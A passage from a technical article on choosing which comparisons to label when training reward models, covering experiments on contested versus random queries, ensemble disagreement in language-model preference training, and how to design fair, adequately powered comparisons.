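| Treeversity#6 | 76.2% | 73.2% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 78.5% | 76.7% |
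| Turkey | 81.7% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 84.2% |

When the model learned from majority labels, querying the most contested images did worse than random sampling on all seven collections, by an average of 4.8 points. When it learned from all the votes, the same rule did worse on six of the seven, and the average loss across all seven was 2.2 points. The smaller loss fits the earlier evidence that soft labels matter most for contested items.

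Choosing images by the model's true excess error did little better than random choice when the model was trained on all the votes, and usually did worse when it was trained only on majority labels. Gleave and Irving's result had raised this possibility. Excess error shows where the current model is wrong, but a label is useful only if it improves predictions on many other images. An odd photograph may have a large error, yet labelling it may barely improve predictions on the rest.

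With majority labels, all nine other selection rules beat random choice on both Plankton and Turkey. The best rule on Plankton, based on the gap between the model's two most likely classes, reached 88.7%. The best on Turkey, based on a Laplace approximation, reached 84.3%. Both were picked as best after the results were known. The contested images were a poor choice even on collections where other selection rules worked.

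The researchers also tested age estimation, in which a model predicts how old people think a face looks. They trained 14 methods on all the votes, with five seeds each. For every method, choosing by true excess error beat random choice, and choosing by label noise did worse than random choice. With an ensemble, for example, the average error was 6.32 years for random choice, 6.12 for excess error and 6.77 for label noise.

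These results concern images, and preferences could turn out differently. Most photographs have a correct label, so raters often disagree because the picture is unclear. With preferences, raters can disagree because one good answer is more accurate and the other is shorter, and labels on such trade-offs are informative. On the other hand, the selection rule in the experiment used the raters' exact votes for free, whereas a designer working with preferences would have to predict the disagreement or pay to measure it. The image results are a good reason not to query the most contested comparisons by default.

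### Savings reported for language models

Some results from language models are much more favourable. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and the algorithm queried the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small reward networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the resulting policy matched one trained by a conventional method on 200,000.

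The tenfold saving came from the selection rule and two other changes. The conventional method collected all its comparisons from the initial policy, then trained the reward model, and then improved the policy. The new algorithm updated the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 prompts, so its later comparisons came from a better policy. It also added a small positive term to the training signal, which stopped performance from collapsing partway through training.

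A fairer baseline in the same paper kept these improvements but picked two of the 16 answers at random for each comparison. In Asghari and colleagues' plots, it performs worse than ensemble disagreement but much better than the conventional method. So the selection rule helped, but part of the tenfold saving came from updating the models continually. The paper's larger figure, a thousandfold saving with a million labels, is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

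The experiment used simulated labels. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback scored both answers in each comparison, and a program used the Bradley–Terry formula to sample a label from those scores. The labels were therefore noisy but all based on one set of scores, and the experiment used the same simulated judge to decide which policy was better at the end. The result shows that ensemble disagreement can work well with a large language model and one consistent judge. It does not show how much of the saving would remain with human raters whose preferences differ.

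The ensemble may also have been better than Gleave and Irving's. Its 100 networks shared one language model, but the researchers added a second network with fixed random weights to each. These random additions keep the networks' predictions different when the labels provide little information about an answer, and training cancels them out where there are plenty of labels. The extra networks increased the total number of parameters by less than 5%, so a diverse ensemble doesn't require training many language models.

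In one of the paper's examples, ensemble disagreement and rater disagreement could rank the same pair very differently. The model was asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, and its answers included "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." This pair had the lowest ensemble disagreement of any pair for that prompt. Human raters who had to pick one might well split evenly, so ranking by rater disagreement would put the pair near the top. The pair with the highest ensemble disagreement was "positive" and "Neutral.", and a label on that pair would at least show which reading the judge prefers.

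Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Active Reward Modeling*, found that each label was significantly more useful when a query could compare answers to different prompts. Their Fisher information rule outperformed other selection rules. For a designer, though, the number of labels a rule saves over random sampling matters more than its rank among other rules, because random sampling needs no ensemble and no extra computing.

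### Giving every arm the same budget

A designer can find out whether the selection rule works better than random sampling for a particular project by running both. Each arm has to use the same total number of labels, including those the rule uses to find contested comparisons. The plan below gives each arm 6,000 labels.

| Arm | How it spends 6,000 labels |
|---|---|
| Random, one label each | 6,000 random pairs |
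| Random, two labels each | 3,000 random pairs |
| Rater disagreement | Two labels on each of 1,500 random pairs, then two on each of the 1,500 new pairs with the highest forecast disagreement |
| Ensemble disagreement | One label on each of 1,000 random pairs, then one on each of 5,000 pairs chosen in batches |

Comparing the rater disagreement arm with 6,000 pairs labeled once each shows which is the better use of a labeling budget. Comparing it with random pairs that also have two labels each separates the effect of selecting pairs from the effect of labeling them twice. A test that counted only the last 3,000 labels in the rater disagreement arm would leave out half of the labels that arm used.

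Some labels can also take longer than others. If raters need a minute to judge a random pair and 90 seconds to judge a contested one, 6,000 random labels take 100 hours and 6,000 contested ones take 150. The random sampling arm should then get 9,000 labels, so that both arms use the same amount of rater time. All arms should also use the same reward model, training procedure and treatment of split votes, since any of these could have a larger effect than the choice of queries.

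The designer should set aside a random test set before any selection starts. Testing on the pairs left in the pool after selection can show a gain that isn't real. Suppose that raters split 60:40 on 20% of the pairs and 95:5 on the rest. Even a perfect reward model can match a single rater's label on only 88% of these pairs. If a selection rule removes all the contested pairs for training, a perfect model could match 95% of the labels on the rest. After random selection, it could still match only 88%, so the two arms could appear to differ by seven points even if their reward models were identical.

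Replaying old labels, as Gleave and Irving did, is much cheaper than collecting new ones. MultiPref would suit a test of rater disagreement because it has four labels per comparison, which a program could reveal one at a time. Gleave and Irving note that replay may underestimate a rule's benefit, because the rule can only pick from pairs already in the dataset. An algorithm that can write new answers may find more informative pairs.

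### How many test pairs and training runs

Small gains in accuracy require large test sets. If a reward model agrees with raters on about 65% of n test pairs, the standard error of that figure is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / n)

With 5,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.67 percentage points. When each arm has its own 5,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference between the arms is √2 times as large, or 0.95 points. An improvement of two points is therefore 2.1 standard errors, just beyond the usual threshold for significance.

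| Test pairs per arm | Standard error of one arm (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) | A two-point gain, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 2.1 |
| 20,000 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 4.2 |

If the true gain is two points, a test with 5,000 pairs per arm will find a significant difference only about 55% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 9,000 pairs per arm.

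Testing both reward models on the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed to detect a difference, because pairs that both models get right or both get wrong no longer add noise. If exactly one model is right on 20% of 5,000 shared pairs, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.63 points, and a two-point gain is 3.2 standard errors.

These calculations treat the reward models as fixed, but retraining a model gives a slightly different result. The confidence interval around Gleave and Irving's 62% implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points between single runs, so each arm needs about 12 runs before a two-point gain reaches two standard errors, however large the test set is. Their larger model, with 1.3 billion parameters, varied less and would need about four runs per arm. Each run has to repeat the whole process, including the random starting batch and every round of selection,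 because retraining on one fixed set of chosen labels would miss the variation that comes from choosing them.

Designers should also fix the rule and the budget in advance. If nine useless rules are tested independently and each has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better than random choice, the chance that at least one does is about 20%.

A gain in accuracy is easier to interpret as a saving in labels. Suppose that random choice gains two points each time the number of labels doubles. A rule that is one point better at the same budget then matches random choice with about 71% as many labels. Whether this 29% saving is worthwhile depends on what labels cost. The same gain in accuracy represents a larger saving when random choice improves more slowly with additional labels, which is one reason modest differences in performance can accompany very large savings.

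### Results by level of agreement

Overall accuracy can hide a gain on contested pairs that comes with a loss on clear ones. Suppose that 80% of test pairs are clear and 20% are contested, and that a reward model trained on randomly chosen pairs is 90% accurate on the clear pairs and 54% accurate on the contested ones. Training on pairs chosen by a rule that favours contested ones might change these figures to 87% and 58%. Overall accuracy would fall from 82.8% to 81.2%, even though accuracy on contested pairs improved as the designer intended. The loss on clear pairs might be acceptable for a chatbot that has to judge tone, but not for one that has to reject wrong answers.

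Reporting results this way requires several labels per pair for at least part of the test set, for example from five raters on a random 1,000 pairs. The designer should use some of the raters' votes to sort the pairs into groups and the remaining votes to score the models, as He and colleagues did with software ratings, so that chance splits in the votes don't distort the groups.

Accuracy is also a poor measure on contested pairs, because it ignores how closely a model predicts the split between raters. If people split 60:40 in favour of A, a model that predicts 0.60 and one that predicts 0.95 both pick the right winner. Their average cross-entropy losses are 0.67 and 1.23, so the loss shows which model has learned about the split. Where the budget allows, the designer should also train a policy on each reward model and have people compare the policies' answers, because the policies differed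 so little in the control tasks.

### Signs that a rule is failing

Selecting queries by disagreement can do much worse than selecting them at random. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, models learned to predict the emotions that people had assigned to Reddit comments, which were selected 500 at a time over 20 rounds. Random selection ended at about 45% accuracy in all three runs. BALD, which selects comments by disagreement among models, ended at 30%, 8% and 20%. The paper attributes BALD's poor results to batches that over-represented rare emotions. The same models' uncertainty estimates were good at flagging likely mistakes, so success at that task does not guarantee good queries.

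A few checks on each batch would catch most problems of this kind.

- Many pairs in the batch are nearly the same. The designer should then limit how many come from one prompt or topic.
- The two answers within a pair mean the same thing. This is the main risk with rater disagreement, and a tie option will reveal it.
- Raters skip pairs or answer "can't tell" more often than they do on random pairs. Reward models often disagree about garbled text because it is unlike their training data, and raters disagree about it because they are guessing.
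- One topic, answer length or type of refusal takes up far more of the batch than of the pool.
- Accuracy on the random test set drops after a batch. In the age estimation experiment, one method trained on single labels had an average error of 7.3 years with random choice and 26.9 years when it selected by its true excess error.

It also helps to keep choosing some queries at random after the test ends. If 50 of the 500 pairs in each batch are random, ten batches supply 500 random pairs. The designer can check how well the current reward model predicts the labels for these pairs before training on them, which gives a running estimate of accuracy that the selection rule cannot bias.
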